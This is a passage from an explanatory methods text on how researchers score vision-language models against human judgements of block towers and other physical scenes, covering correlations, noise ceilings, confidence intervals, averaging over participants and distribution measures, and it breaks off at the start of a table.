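*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology to such cases. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on something. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Sometimes a fairer test confirms a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to one, but he still failed to learn its grammar.

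A model that represents a slant in detail but answers "45" is in some ways like the baby. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* reports similar evidence for towers. Activity inside the models predicted a tower's stability well, but the models did not answer reliably on tasks they had not been trained for. Whether this counts as competence is debatable, since a network can contain information it cannot use.

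Firestone recommends making a comparison fairer by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. Showing people the still diagrams of the colliding balls would give them the machine's limits. Giving the machine human limits matters especially when the model is meant to match people's answers rather than the truth, because people's limits shape their answers. Battaglia and colleagues' simulation, for example, matched people best when the blocks' positions included some error. A model with the same grasp of physics but more accurate vision would be right more often and might match people less well.

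It is harder to decide how much reasoning to allow a model before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. By that standard, a one-token limit is unfair. But the participants took only about five seconds over each judgement, and a model that works through a page of geometry is arguably doing a different task.

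### One specification for both

People and models often get different instructions because a researcher rewrites the experiment as a prompt. CogGym reduces this risk by storing each experiment as one structured description, in a format Wu and colleagues call Experiment Markup Language. The description contains the instructions, pictures, questions and answer scales. One program turns it into a web page for people, and another turns it into a prompt for a model. The prompt describes the model as a participant in a cognitive science experiment and specifies a fixed reply format so that software can extract the numerical answer.

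An AI agent writes the first version of each description. A researcher then compares the wording, practice trials, trial order and timing of the resulting web page with those of the original experiment and sends back corrections. Wu and colleagues ran 15 of the converted experiments on new participants, whose averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84. This is good evidence that the web versions preserve the experiments, though it can't show that the prompt is an equally good version for a model.

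Even with identical wording, some differences remain between the conditions for people and models. A person judging the fiftieth tower has seen 49 others and may have adjusted to the range of the set. CogGym builds a separate prompt for each trial from the instructions, the picture and the questions, so the model judges each tower without having seen the others. Practice can also affect the comparison. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment on nested sentences in which people outperformed language models after receiving training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

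Unlike the models, participants in the tower studies earned a small bonus for each correct answer, which encourages them to say what they think will happen. The published prompts for those studies mention no reward, and it isn't clear that mentioning one would affect a model the way money affects a person. People may also get tired or bored during a long study, whereas models have no sense of its length, and any resulting carelessness becomes part of the human average.

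### Has the model seen the experiment before?

Published pictures and answers may end up in a model's training data, and a model that had memorised the human averages could match them without judging anything. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues considered this extremely unlikely in their 2025 study. They argued that the problems require reasoning, so models could not simply have memorised the solutions. They also noted that the human answers and the ground truth are usually in separate data files. Matching these files to the pictures, they argued, would be hard to automate and would yield very few examples.

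The first argument is weak, since recalling a stored answer requires no reasoning. The second was reasonable for models from 2023 and early 2024 but is weaker now. With AI agents helping and a researcher checking the result, CogGym can convert old experimental materials into a standard form in about an hour per experiment. The resulting files give each trial an identifier that links its picture and question to the average human answer. The need to do this matching used to protect the data, but future models could train on the files.

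Wu and colleagues tested whether models had already seen 175 experiments by showing them the materials, without titles or human data, and asking which paper they came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models that came closer to the right title for an experiment did not match people significantly better on it. This is mildly reassuring, but a model could have memorised people's answers without being able to name the paper. Memorised answers would normally raise a correlation, so prior exposure is a greater worry for high scores than for low ones. Testing on new pictures, with human answers collected after the model's training ended, rules out memorised answers more convincingly.

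## How is the correlation with participant averages computed?

Once the model's replies are numbers, each item has a pair of values: the participant average, x, and the model's answer, y. The usual model-human correlation is Pearson's r. Its formula uses how far each value lies from the mean for all items, written x̄ for people and ȳ for the model:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

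Six more invented towers show the arithmetic. People's answers average 51.7% and the model's ratings average 50.

| Tower | People saying "fall" (%) | Model's rating | People minus mean | Model minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | −41.7 | −30 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 | −26.7 | −20 | 533 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | −11.7 | −20 | 233 |
| 4 | 60 | 70 | 8.3 | 20 | 167 |
| 5 | 80 | 60 | 28.3 | 10 | 283 |
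| 6 | 95 | 90 | 43.3 | 40 | 1,733 |

The products add up to 4,200, allowing for rounding. They are all positive because people's averages and the model's ratings are always on the same side of their own means. For the bottom of the formula, the squared differences add up to 5,333 for people and 3,800 for the model, and the square root of 5,333 × 3,800 is 4,502. So r = 4,200 / 4,502 = 0.93, and R² = 0.87. The best straight line for predicting people's averages from the model's ratings would account for 87% of the variance in those averages.

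Towers 1 and 6, the two clearest cases, account for 71% of the 4,200. Without them, r for the other four towers is only 0.82, although the model's answers are the same. An experiment with many borderline towers will therefore tend to give a lower correlation than one with many obvious ones, so a difference in r between two experiments may come from the choice of pictures.

### Level, scale and order

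If we halve every rating and add 40, the model's six ratings become 50, 55, 55, 75, 70 and 85. The model no longer rates any tower as more likely to stand than to fall, not even tower 1, which 90% of people expected to stand. Yet r is still exactly 0.93. Adding 40 raises the mean by the same amount as each rating, so the differences from the mean don't change. Halving the ratings halves both the top and bottom of the formula, so it cancels out.

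Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the values. It is Pearson's formula applied to their ranks, with tied values sharing the average of their ranks. Mean absolute error, unlike these correlations, depends on level and scale. It is the average distance between the model's answer and the participant average, so lower is better.

| Model's ratings for towers 1 to 6 | Pearson's r | Spearman | Mean absolute error |
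|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 30, 70, 60, 90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 10 |
| The same, halved, plus 40 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 20 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 34 |
| 50 every time | undefined | undefined | 27 |

The third row has a perfect rank correlation but the largest error in the table. Answering 50 to everything would give ratings closer to people's on average. A correlation is enough to support the claim that the model and people rate the same towers as shaky, but the error matters more if a researcher wants to use the model's ratings in place of people's.

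The difference appears in *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), where people and five vision-language models saw an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. The rank correlations between models and people ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, so the models ordered the alterations much as people did. But when the alteration was a severe change of shape or the removal of many parts, people's average rating fell below 3, while most models' ratings stayed between 4 and 6.

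In their study of five models, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used mean absolute error when the question was how many blocks would fall. An error measured in blocks is easy to understand but hard to judge without a comparison, since an error of two blocks is more serious for a small heap than for a large one. They added a baseline that always guessed half the number of blocks in the picture.

R² can mean the squared correlation, but many statistics packages also use the name for 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the total variance, which treats the model's answers as predictions without first fitting a line. On the six towers, this second version is 0.86 for the original ratings and 0.41 for the halved ones, while the squared correlation is 0.87 for both. Unlike the second version, the squared correlation can't be negative, so it hides the direction of the relation, and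 a model with r = −0.6 gets the same R² as one with r = 0.6.

### Which numbers go into the pairs?

For CogGym, Wu and colleagues use the squared Pearson correlation. When people answered on a slider, each item gives one pair of means. For multiple choice, every option gives a pair: the share of runs in which the model chose it and the share of people who did. (For questions that ask for a ranking, they use Spearman's correlation between the mean rankings.)

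Under the multiple-choice rule, a general leaning towards one answer can lower the correlation a lot, even though the same bias wouldn't affect it with a slider. Suppose the six ratings above are the percentages of runs in which a model answered "fall" rather than "stand". Tower 1 now gives two pairs, 10 and 20 for "fall" and 90 and 80 for "stand". Since the two options add up to 100, both means are exactly 50, and a leaning towards "fall" no longer drops out of the calculation. The original answers still get r = 0.93, but the halved and raised ones get 0.64.

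Options that nobody would choose have the opposite effect. For example, a model might choose "fall" in half its runs and "stand" in the other half, whatever the tower. With only these two options, the proportions never vary, so r is undefined. If the question also offers "float away", and neither people nor the model ever pick it, r is 0.70 only because the model rules out an absurd answer, giving "float away" zero and the other options more, as people do.

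Wu and colleagues calculate one R² for each type of answer and scale in an experiment, average these, and then average across experiments. The square root of such an average is generally higher than the mean correlation. For example, two experiments with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean correlation of 0.5, but their mean R² is 0.41, which has a square root of 0.64.

Two unrelated sets of answers still have an average R² above zero, because squaring makes negative correlations positive. The average is about 1/(n − 1) for n items, which is 0.20 for six towers, 0.06 for 18 and 0.01 for 100. Wu and colleagues measured this chance average by generating random answers 1,000 times and scoring them the way they scored the models. The mean R² was 0.07 for text experiments, 0.05 for pictures and 0.03 for videos. Qwen3.5 2B, a small model, scored 0.08 on the pictures, barely better than random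 answers.

### The "pseudo r"

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues' study of five models calculates its main scores differently from correlations with participant averages, although the two look alike. For the photographs of towers, the calculation was as follows.

1. Fit a regression that predicts each participant's answer to each photograph from the model's answer to the same photograph. The regression was a mixed-effects one, meaning that it estimates one overall relation while allowing groups of answers, such as all those from one person, to differ from it.
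2. Calculate a Bayesian R², which is the variance of the regression's predictions divided by the sum of that variance and the remaining, unexplained variance. "Bayesian" here means that the method gives a range of plausible values rather than a single one.
3. Take the square root and attach the sign of the regression coefficient, so that a model whose answers run opposite to people's gets a negative score.

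The regression used 10,700 individual answers (107 people times 100 photographs) instead of 100 averages, which makes the scores much lower. Suppose 100 people had judged each of the six invented towers. An ordinary correlation between the model's ratings and their 600 yes-or-no answers would be 0.56, compared with 0.93 for the averages. Even a model that gave the exact percentage for every tower would reach only 0.60, because each person's answer is either yes or no, not a percentage.

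For GPT-4V on the photographs, the R² was 0.066, a pseudo r of 0.26. The same calculation for people, in which Schulze Buschoff and colleagues predicted individual answers from the human average, gave an R² of 0.354, a pseudo r of 0.59. GPT-4V's 0.26 should be compared with this 0.59, not with the 0.69 that Lerer and colleagues reported for PhysNet, which is a correlation with averages.

The large number of answers also makes the result look more certain than it probably is. GPT-4V's regression coefficient was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 1.04 to 1.27, which is about as narrow as one would expect from 10,700 independent answers. But GPT-4V judged only 100 photographs, and people tend to make the same mistakes about the same tower. The narrow interval suggests that the regression didn't allow for differences between photographs. If so, the interval indicates how stable the coefficient would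 be if more people judged these photographs, but gives very little indication of what would happen with new ones.

The error bars on the pseudo r can't cross zero, because they come from the square root of R², which is never negative. Fuyu's ratings of whether ball B went through the gate had a coefficient of 0.26 with an interval from −0.08 to 0.61, which is compatible with no relation. On a chart of the pseudo r, the error bar for the same result stays above zero.

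The paper's methods section doesn't quite match its results. For the block heaps and the astronaut task, the methods section describes a "mean Pearson correlation" with participants, but the results give regression coefficients and R², or the error in blocks. The methods section also describes the tower regression as linear, while the results describe it as logistic, the usual kind for yes-or-no answers. The results and chart captions are probably the better guide, because they agree with each other for the towers and the responsibility ratings. A mean of separate correlations, one per participant, would normally be lower than a correlation with the participant average, for the same reason that the pseudo r is lower.

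### Error consistency

In their later study with Cubeworld, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues dropped correlations for the comparison with people and used error consistency, measured by Cohen's kappa. It starts from the observation that two judges who are usually right will agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If judge i is right on a proportion pᵢ of the items and judge j on a proportion pⱼ, the agreement to expect by chance is

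c_exp = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

where the first term covers both being right and the second both being wrong. With c_obs as the proportion of items on which they actually gave the same answer,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two judges who are each 65% accurate, about as accurate as people are on the photographs, should agree on 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 54.5% of the items by chance. If they agree on 60%, kappa is only (0.60 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.12, because most of that agreement is expected by chance.

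Kappa uses only the final answers, so a model that gives "fall" a probability of 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%. Kappa also can't reach 1 when two judges differ in accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and a person who is right 65% of the time can agree on at most 75% of items, and only if the person makes all of the model's mistakes. Chance agreement is 62%, so the highest possible kappa is 0.34. A low kappa for a very accurate model may therefore mean only that the model makes few mistakes.

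With the formula above, a judge who is always right has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone who makes mistakes, because observed and expected agreement both equal the other judge's accuracy. The Cubeworld study gives this formula but also reports high kappas between models and the ground truth, which the formula can't produce. Those kappas presumably come from the more common version of Cohen's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from how often each judge says "yes" rather than how often each is right. If both judges say "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the 60% agreement in the example gives a kappa of 0.20 instead of 0.12. It isn't clear which version was used for people, so small differences between their kappas and those in other papers don't mean much.

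There is also no participant average here. The researchers calculated a kappa for the model with each person separately and took the mean.

### How sure can anyone be with 18 clips?

All of these scores depend on which items the experimenters happened to use. For a Pearson correlation r over n items, a standard way to approximate the 95% confidence interval is to convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and convert both ends back to r. With r = 0.60 and 18 items, z is 0.693 and the margin is 0.506, so the interval runs from 0.187 to 1.199 for z and from 0.18 to 0.83 for r.

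| Items | Experiment with that many | 95% interval for r = 0.60 | The same as R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Colliding balls | 0.18 to 0.83 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| 42 | Heaps of blocks | 0.36 to 0.76 | 0.13 to 0.58 |
| 100 | Photographs of towers | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.21 to 0.51 |

With 18 clips, a correlation of 0.60 could reflect anything from almost no relation to a very close one. Even the correlation of 0.93 for the six invented towers has an interval from 0.50 to 0.99. These intervals are only approximate because the method assumes that the values follow a rough bell curve, and shares near 0% or 100% do not.

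*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) reports a rank correlation with people's judgements of contrast of 0.54 for Claude and Grok, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.215), and 0.79 for Gemini, which was (p = 0.036). These p-values are what seven images would give. With 42 images, a correlation of 0.54 would have been highly significant. With seven, the gap between 0.54 and 0.79 could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that Gemini is closer to people than Claude.

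Bootstrap resampling is a more flexible way to get an interval. With 18 clips, the researcher draws 18 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some clips appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then calculates r for this new set. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the r values form the interval. To compare two models, the researcher records the difference between their correlations in each repetition, using the same resampled clips for both because a clip that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

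Wu and colleagues resample items this way. In a chart comparing Claude Opus 4.7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, they left out every experiment in which either model's interval for R² was wider than 0.4. By the approximation above, an experiment with a correlation of 0.60 over 42 items would be left out, because its interval for R² is 0.45 wide.

Resampling participants instead shows how much r depends on who took part. This means drawing 107 people at random from the 107, again with replacement, and recalculating the average for each photograph and then r. The photographs stay fixed, and with a hundred or more people the averages barely change, so the interval can be very narrow even if the photographs are few and unusual. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about people in general and towers in general has to resample both participants and photographs in each repetition.

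In the Cubeworld study, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues computed intervals for the comparisons with people by resampling the kappas of the model-person pairs, and for the comparisons with the ground truth by resampling the items. The intervals for the comparisons with people therefore reflect uncertainty from the choice of participants but not from the choice of towers. Both kinds of interval appear side by side in the same chart, although they measure different uncertainties.

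### Pooling conditions

The easiest way to get more items is to combine several conditions of an experiment, such as short and tall towers. This can raise r a great deal even if the model matches people no more closely. Suppose 10%, 20% and 30% of people expect three short towers to fall, and 70%, 80% and 90% expect the same of three tall ones. A model rates the short towers 25, 10 and 25 and the tall ones 85, 70 and 85. The correlation is 0 within each group of three but 0.94 over all six towers, entirely because the model, like people, rates tall towers as riskier than short ones.

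In the study of invented names, for example, Tür and colleagues altered the objects in seven ways, such as removing parts, deforming the shape or shifting the colour, at eight strengths each. The rank correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash and people was 0.905 over all 56 combinations. It was lower within each kind of alteration, including 0.88 for degraded style, 0.43 for changes of texture and 0.40 for deformed shapes. Both people and models lower their ratings far more when an object loses parts than when its colour changes, and this shared difference raises the overall correlation.

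But each separate correlation uses only eight points. The interval for 0.40 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so it is weak evidence that Gemini and people disagree about deformed shapes. A high pooled correlation also isn't always misleading. GPT-4o mini's was nearly the same as Gemini's, at 0.915, and its correlations within four of the seven kinds were above 0.92. The paper also reports the overall correlation with one kind left out at a time, which was between 0.86 and 0.92 for Gemini. This shows that no single kind of alteration is responsible for the result, but it can't remove the effect of pooling, because the other six kinds are still pooled.

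Pooling can also lower a correlation. If a researcher asks about the six invented towers in two wordings, and the model gives its original ratings for one and the halved and raised ratings for the other, r is 0.93 for each wording but 0.83 for both together. CogGym pools conditions whenever they use the same type of answer and the same scale, even if they ask about different things, so its scores for single experiments can be too high or too low, depending on how the conditions differ.

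Whether the difference between conditions should count depends on what the researcher wants to know. Tall towers look less stable to people, so a model that misses this difference misses part of how people judge towers. But a model can pick up such a difference from one crude feature of the picture. To test whether the model also matches people within each condition, a researcher can subtract each condition's mean from the human averages and from the model's answers before calculating r. In the example with short and tall towers, this lowers r from 0.94 to 0. For the Cubeworld towers, the researcher would subtract the mean for each height, which keeps all 120 towers in one calculation instead of splitting them into six sets of 20.

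## What does averaging over participants do to the score?

A model's answers usually correlate more strongly with the average of many people's answers than with any one person's. Suppose a model's ratings of some towers correlate with each person's at 0.30 on average, and so do any two people's ratings with each other. The model's ratings would then correlate at 0.49 with the average of ten people's ratings and at 0.54 with the average of a hundred people's. The correlation rises even though the model's ratings haven't changed and are no closer to any individual's.

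### Where the increase comes from

To calculate the size of the increase, let r(1) be the model's mean correlation with one participant, ρ the mean correlation between two participants, and n the number of participants in the average.

1. Rescale each person's answers, and the model's, so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the items. The correlation between two people, or between a person and the model, is then the mean of the products of their answers.
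2. The mean product of the model's answers and the participant average is the mean of its products with the separate participants. This is r(1), however many participants there are.
3. The variance of the participant average depends on all n² pairings of participants. In n of them a person is paired with themselves, which contributes 1, and the other n(n − 1) contribute ρ on average. The variance is therefore [n + n(n − 1)ρ] / n², which equals ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.
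4. Dividing r(1) by the square root of this variance gives the model's correlation with the average:

r(n) = r(1) × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

With ten people and ρ = 0.30, the square root is √(10/3.7) = 1.64, which turns 0.30 into 0.49. Averaging leaves the top of the fraction alone and shrinks the bottom, because people's individual slips and quirks partly cancel. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the same variance for committees whose members make correlated errors, and notes that it can't fall below ρ however large the committee grows. Most of the increase therefore comes early. Even with infinitely many participants, the model in the example would only reach 0.55. (For real experiments the formula is approximate, because researchers normally average the raw answers, and people who use more of the scale then count for more.)

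Averaging raises the score most when participants agree least. If the correlation between participants, ρ, is only 0.05, a model with a mean correlation of 0.10 with individuals has a correlation of 0.41 with the average of a hundred participants.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 experiment on this effect, in which Gordon had 200 people rank ten items by weight. Individual rankings correlated with the true order at 0.41 on average, but the averaged ranking correlated with it at 0.94. Errors cancel this well only when they are largely independent. People's errors about block towers often aren't independent, which is why the average ratings of Battaglia and colleagues' participants still correlated with the ground truth at only 0.64.

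### Closer to the average than people are

Researchers can score a person in the same way, by correlating their judgements with the average of everybody else's. In the example with ρ = 0.30, a typical person scores 0.54 against the other 99, the same as the model. A model whose mean correlation with individuals is 0.45 scores 0.81, so it correlates more strongly with the average than most of the participants do.

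*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports such a case. GPT-5's ratings correlated more strongly with the group average than 29 of the 36 participants' ratings did, with each participant's own ratings excluded from the average they were compared with. The paper also discusses how many people one would have to average to match the model. By the formula, the model that scored 0.81 does about as well as an average of five people.

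The model can score higher than most participants without being more human than they are, because each person's answers contain noise that the average lacks. A model that reproduced the average exactly would score higher than every participant. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for a single participant should be suspicious of a score of 0.81, because hardly any participant would score that high.

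### The highest possible score

Even a perfect model wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, since a different group of participants would have given slightly different averages. The noise ceiling estimates the highest correlation such a model could reach. The usual calculation starts from split-half reliability.

1. Divide the participants at random into two halves, average each half's answers to every item, and correlate the two sets of averages. Repeat with many random divisions and take the mean. Suppose it is 0.80.
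2. This is the reliability of an average over half the participants. The Spearman-Brown correction, 2r / (1 + r), estimates the reliability for all of them: 1.60 / 1.80 = 0.89.
3. Take the square root, which is 0.94. This is the highest correlation with the participant averages that one could expect from a model.

Courrieu, Brand-D'abrescia and colleagues (2010), in *Validated intraclass correlation statistics to test item performance models*, treat each average as a true value for the item plus noise whose variance is proportional to 1/n. When two groups' averages are compared, both contain noise. A model that gave the true values would have no noise of its own, so it would predict a group's averages better than a second group could. Its correlation with those averages would equal the square root of the correlation between the two groups' averages.

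A model that is far from perfect can therefore predict a group's responses better than another group of people does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) gives an example from opinion surveys. On one measure concerning ideology, the two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.35, but a fine-tuned language model correlated with a half-sample at 0.47. The ceiling for predicting a half-sample was √0.35, or 0.59, so the model still had room to improve.

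The average of n participants has a reliability of nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). *SCRIBE* (2026), a study that collected human ratings of meaning, calculated ceilings both from this formula and from split halves, and the two methods agreed to within 0.005. The table applies the formula to the model from the beginning, which has a correlation of 0.30 with individual participants.

| People in the average | Model's correlation | Reliability | Ceiling | Correlation ÷ ceiling |
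|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

The last column stays the same because the model's correlation and the ceiling rise together. Researchers can divide by the ceiling to compare scores from experiments with different numbers of participants, but the result becomes unstable if the reliability is low or estimated from few items.

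A ceiling alone is a poor measure of how well individuals agree, because it also rises with the number of people averaged. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares a panel of three experts with a panel of five crowd workers. For ratings of coherence, single experts agreed better than single crowd workers did (0.56 against 0.49), but the larger crowd panel had the higher ceiling (0.91 against 0.89). With three crowd workers instead of five, the crowd's ceiling would have been 0.86.

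Reliability also depends on the choice of items. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners judged whether two clips came from the same speaker. When both clips came from one recording, the averages hardly differed between pairs, and reliability was low even though about 37 people had judged each pair. A set made up only of borderline towers could have the same problem.

Reliability also differs between tasks. *Accounting for item variance in large-scale databases* (Rey and Courrieu, 2010) analysed how long people took to decide whether strings of letters were Dutch words. The average over 39 participants had a reliability of 0.845. In an experiment on identifying English words, reaching the same reliability would have required 90 participants.

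Rey and Courrieu add that a model that explains more variance than the reliability allows has probably overfitted, meaning it reproduces the noise in this particular sample. A vision-language model could exceed that limit if a researcher chose its prompt using the same human answers, or if it had memorised the published averages.

If the model's answers vary from run to run, the highest possible correlation is lower. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares neural networks with people's ratings of how authentic images look, estimates this maximum as √(human reliability × model reliability). With reliabilities of 0.89 for people and 0.80 for the model, the maximum is 0.84, compared with 0.94 if the model's answers never varied. Averaging over several runs makes the model's answers more reliable, just as averaging over participants does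 for human answers.

Battaglia and colleagues had two groups of participants rate towers, one with feedback and one without, and the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.95. That puts the ceiling for a perfect model at about 0.97, so their simulation's score of 0.92 left little for a better model to explain.

Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, tested people and four models on a game in which a player works out which of 12 abstract shapes another player is describing. With the conversation in its original order, the models' accuracy on each trial correlated with people's at 0.10 to 0.27. The split-half correlation between people was 0.42, and Tan and colleagues don't mention applying a Spearman-Brown correction to it. If 0.42 is uncorrected, the full sample's reliability is 0.59 and the highest correlation a model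 could be expected to reach is 0.77, so the models were further from that ceiling than the comparison with 0.42 suggests. Tan and colleagues also think 0.42 is too low, because some halves lacked answers to some of the trials.

### Why the human R² is 0.354 in one study and 0.95 in another

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues report a human R² of 0.354 for the photographs of towers, which is how well the average predicts one person's answers. Wu and colleagues report about 0.95 for the picture experiments in CogGym, but this is how well one group's averages predict another group's. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't by itself show that people agree less about towers than about other things.

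The formulas above roughly convert one into the other. The average of a large group correlates with a single person at about √ρ, so an R² of 0.354 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35. At that ρ, averages over 107 people have a reliability of 0.98. On CogGym's scale, which squares the reliability, the human figure for the towers would be about 0.97. The conversion is only rough because it treats R² as a squared correlation, whereas Schulze Buschoff and colleagues took it from a mixed-effects logistic regression.

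The same conversion makes the models easier to compare. GPT-4V's pseudo r of 0.26 with individual answers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 with the average of the 107 participants. PhysNet, the network that Lerer and colleagues trained on towers, had a correlation of 0.69 with the average of ten people. If those ten agreed with one another as well as the 107 did, PhysNet's correlation with the larger group's average would be about 0.74. This comparison is still rough because the two models didn't judge the same selection of photographs.

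CogGym's human figure is slightly lower than the highest score a model could reach. Courrieu and colleagues showed that the highest R² a model can reach equals the reliability of the data. Wu and colleagues estimate reliability by correcting each split-half correlation, but they then square it, which estimates how well a second group of the same size would do. If the squared value is 0.95, a perfect model could reach an R² of about 0.97. Their human figure for pictures also covers only 33 experiments, because many data sets had too few individual answers or none. On nearly the same set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's R² was 0.53, compared with 0.58 on all the picture experiments.

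Another problem with predicting individuals from the average is that a person's own answers may be part of it. If 14 people answered entirely at random, each would still have a correlation of about 0.27 with an average that included them. Wu and colleagues avoid this because nobody belongs to both halves of a split. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues describe a regression between individual people and the mean over people, but don't say whether they left out each person's own answers. Assuming their mean included everyone, the table gives estimates of their human R² with each person's own answers left out.

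| Question | People | Human R² as reported | With own answers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tower stable? | 107 | 0.354 | about 0.34 |
| How responsible is the block? | 35 | 0.268 | about 0.23 |
| Did ball B go through the gate? | 14 | 0.556 | about 0.49 |
| Would B have gone through without A? | 13 | 0.698 | about 0.65 |

Averaging over participants hardly matters for the towers. For the balls, where few people took part, it could make the gap between models and people look larger than it is. None of the models came close to even the lower figures, though, so the study's main conclusion wouldn't change.

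### What the average leaves out

If 60% of people say that a tower will fall, everyone may be unsure, or 60% may be certain that it will fall and the other 40% certain that it won't. Individual ratings on a slider from 0 to 100 would distinguish these cases, but the average could be 60 in both.

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* gives the example of the photograph known as The Dress. Pooling everyone's answers suggests great uncertainty about its colours, yet each viewer is sure of what they see. Ying and colleagues also had 117 people answer questions from nine AI benchmarks with sliders and rate their confidence. On some items about irony and fantasy worlds, people were confident and their ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. On other items, people confidently chose ratings in the middle, so a middling rating doesn't necessarily mean doubt. Participants gave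 one statement from a benchmark on social support an average supportiveness rating of 69 out of 100, although the benchmark's answer key labels it unsupportive.

Ying and colleagues also distinguish disagreement about the answer from differences in how people interpret the question. When people rate how responsible a block is for others staying on a table, for example, some might consider the number of blocks it holds up and others the proportion. Part of the spread in their ratings would then come from how they interpret "responsible", not from how they understand the physics.

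An average can even fit a rule that nobody uses. The psychologist William Estes warned about this in 1956 in the case of learning curves. If each person masters a task suddenly, but at different times, the group's average performance improves gradually, as though everyone learned bit by bit. In 1987 Robert Siegler found a similar problem in research on children's addition. Average solution times fitted the theory that children count up from the larger number, yet the children used this strategy on only about a third of the problems.

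The same illusion could arise when people judge block towers. In this invented example, half of the participants judge only by height and the other half only by overhang. The numbers are their ratings of how likely each tower is to fall.

| Tower | People judging by height | People judging by overhang | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, straight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tall, straight | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Short, overhanging | 0 | 100 | 50 |
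| Tall, overhanging | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model that weighs height and overhang equally has a correlation of 1 with the averages, although no participant combines the two. A model that judges by height alone, exactly as half of the participants do, gets only 0.71. The noise ceiling does not reveal this problem, because with many participants, both halves of a random split contain about as many people who judge by height as by overhang, so their averages agree almost perfectly.

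The calculation of the ceiling treats all differences between people as noise, including lasting ones like these. Courrieu and colleagues acknowledge in describing their method that the noise term can include ways in which particular people respond to particular items. Adelman, Marquis, Sabatos-DeVito and Estes criticised averaging over participants for this reason in 2013. Courrieu and Rey replied in *General or Idiosyncratic Item Effects* with further evidence that such individual effects are real and stable, so the two sides agree on this point.

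Researchers need several answers from the same person to the same item to separate lasting differences between people from noise. If people agree with their own earlier answers more than with other people's, some of the disagreement between them is lasting. Battaglia and colleagues' participants rated every tower six times, so this check is possible with their data, but it is not possible when each person gives only one answer per photograph.

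### Comparing whole distributions

Researchers can compare response distributions instead of averages. A response distribution shows how many people gave each answer. CogGym uses two measures of the difference between distributions, both ranging from 0 (identical) to 1.

For sliders, Wu and colleagues use the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the distance they move. Suppose 60% of people give a tower 100 and 40% give it 0, while a model answers 60 in every run. Both averages are 60, so a comparison of averages finds no difference. But to match people, 60% of the model's answers would have to move up by 40 points and the rest down by 60. The earth mover's distance is therefore 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 points, or 0.48 of the scale.

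A model that always answered 100 would have a smaller distance, 0.40, because only 40% of its answers would have to move. Its average would be 40 points too high, so a model with a better average can have a worse distribution.

For multiple choice, they use a measure based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If pᵢ is the share of people choosing option i, qᵢ is the model's share, and mᵢ is halfway between them,

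JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Suppose people and the model choose whether the same tower will "fall" or "stand". 60% of people choose "fall", and the model always does. The halfway shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The two sums are 0.15 for people and 0.32 for the model, so the divergence, which is their average, is 0.24. CogGym's appendix refers in one place to the Jensen-Shannon distance instead, so it isn't entirely clear which scale CogGym's scores use. The distance is normally the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.49 here.

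The Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options, unlike the earth mover's distance. If everyone rates a tower 7 out of 7, a model that always answers 6 gets the worst possible divergence (1), and so does a model that always answers 1. This is a reason not to use the divergence for slider ratings.

Wu and colleagues asked each model to predict the distribution of people's answers and compared the prediction with the actual distribution. They also compared the answers of two random halves of the participants with each other, and people's answers with a baseline in which every answer is equally likely.

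| Experiments | Best model | Two halves of the participants | All answers equally likely |
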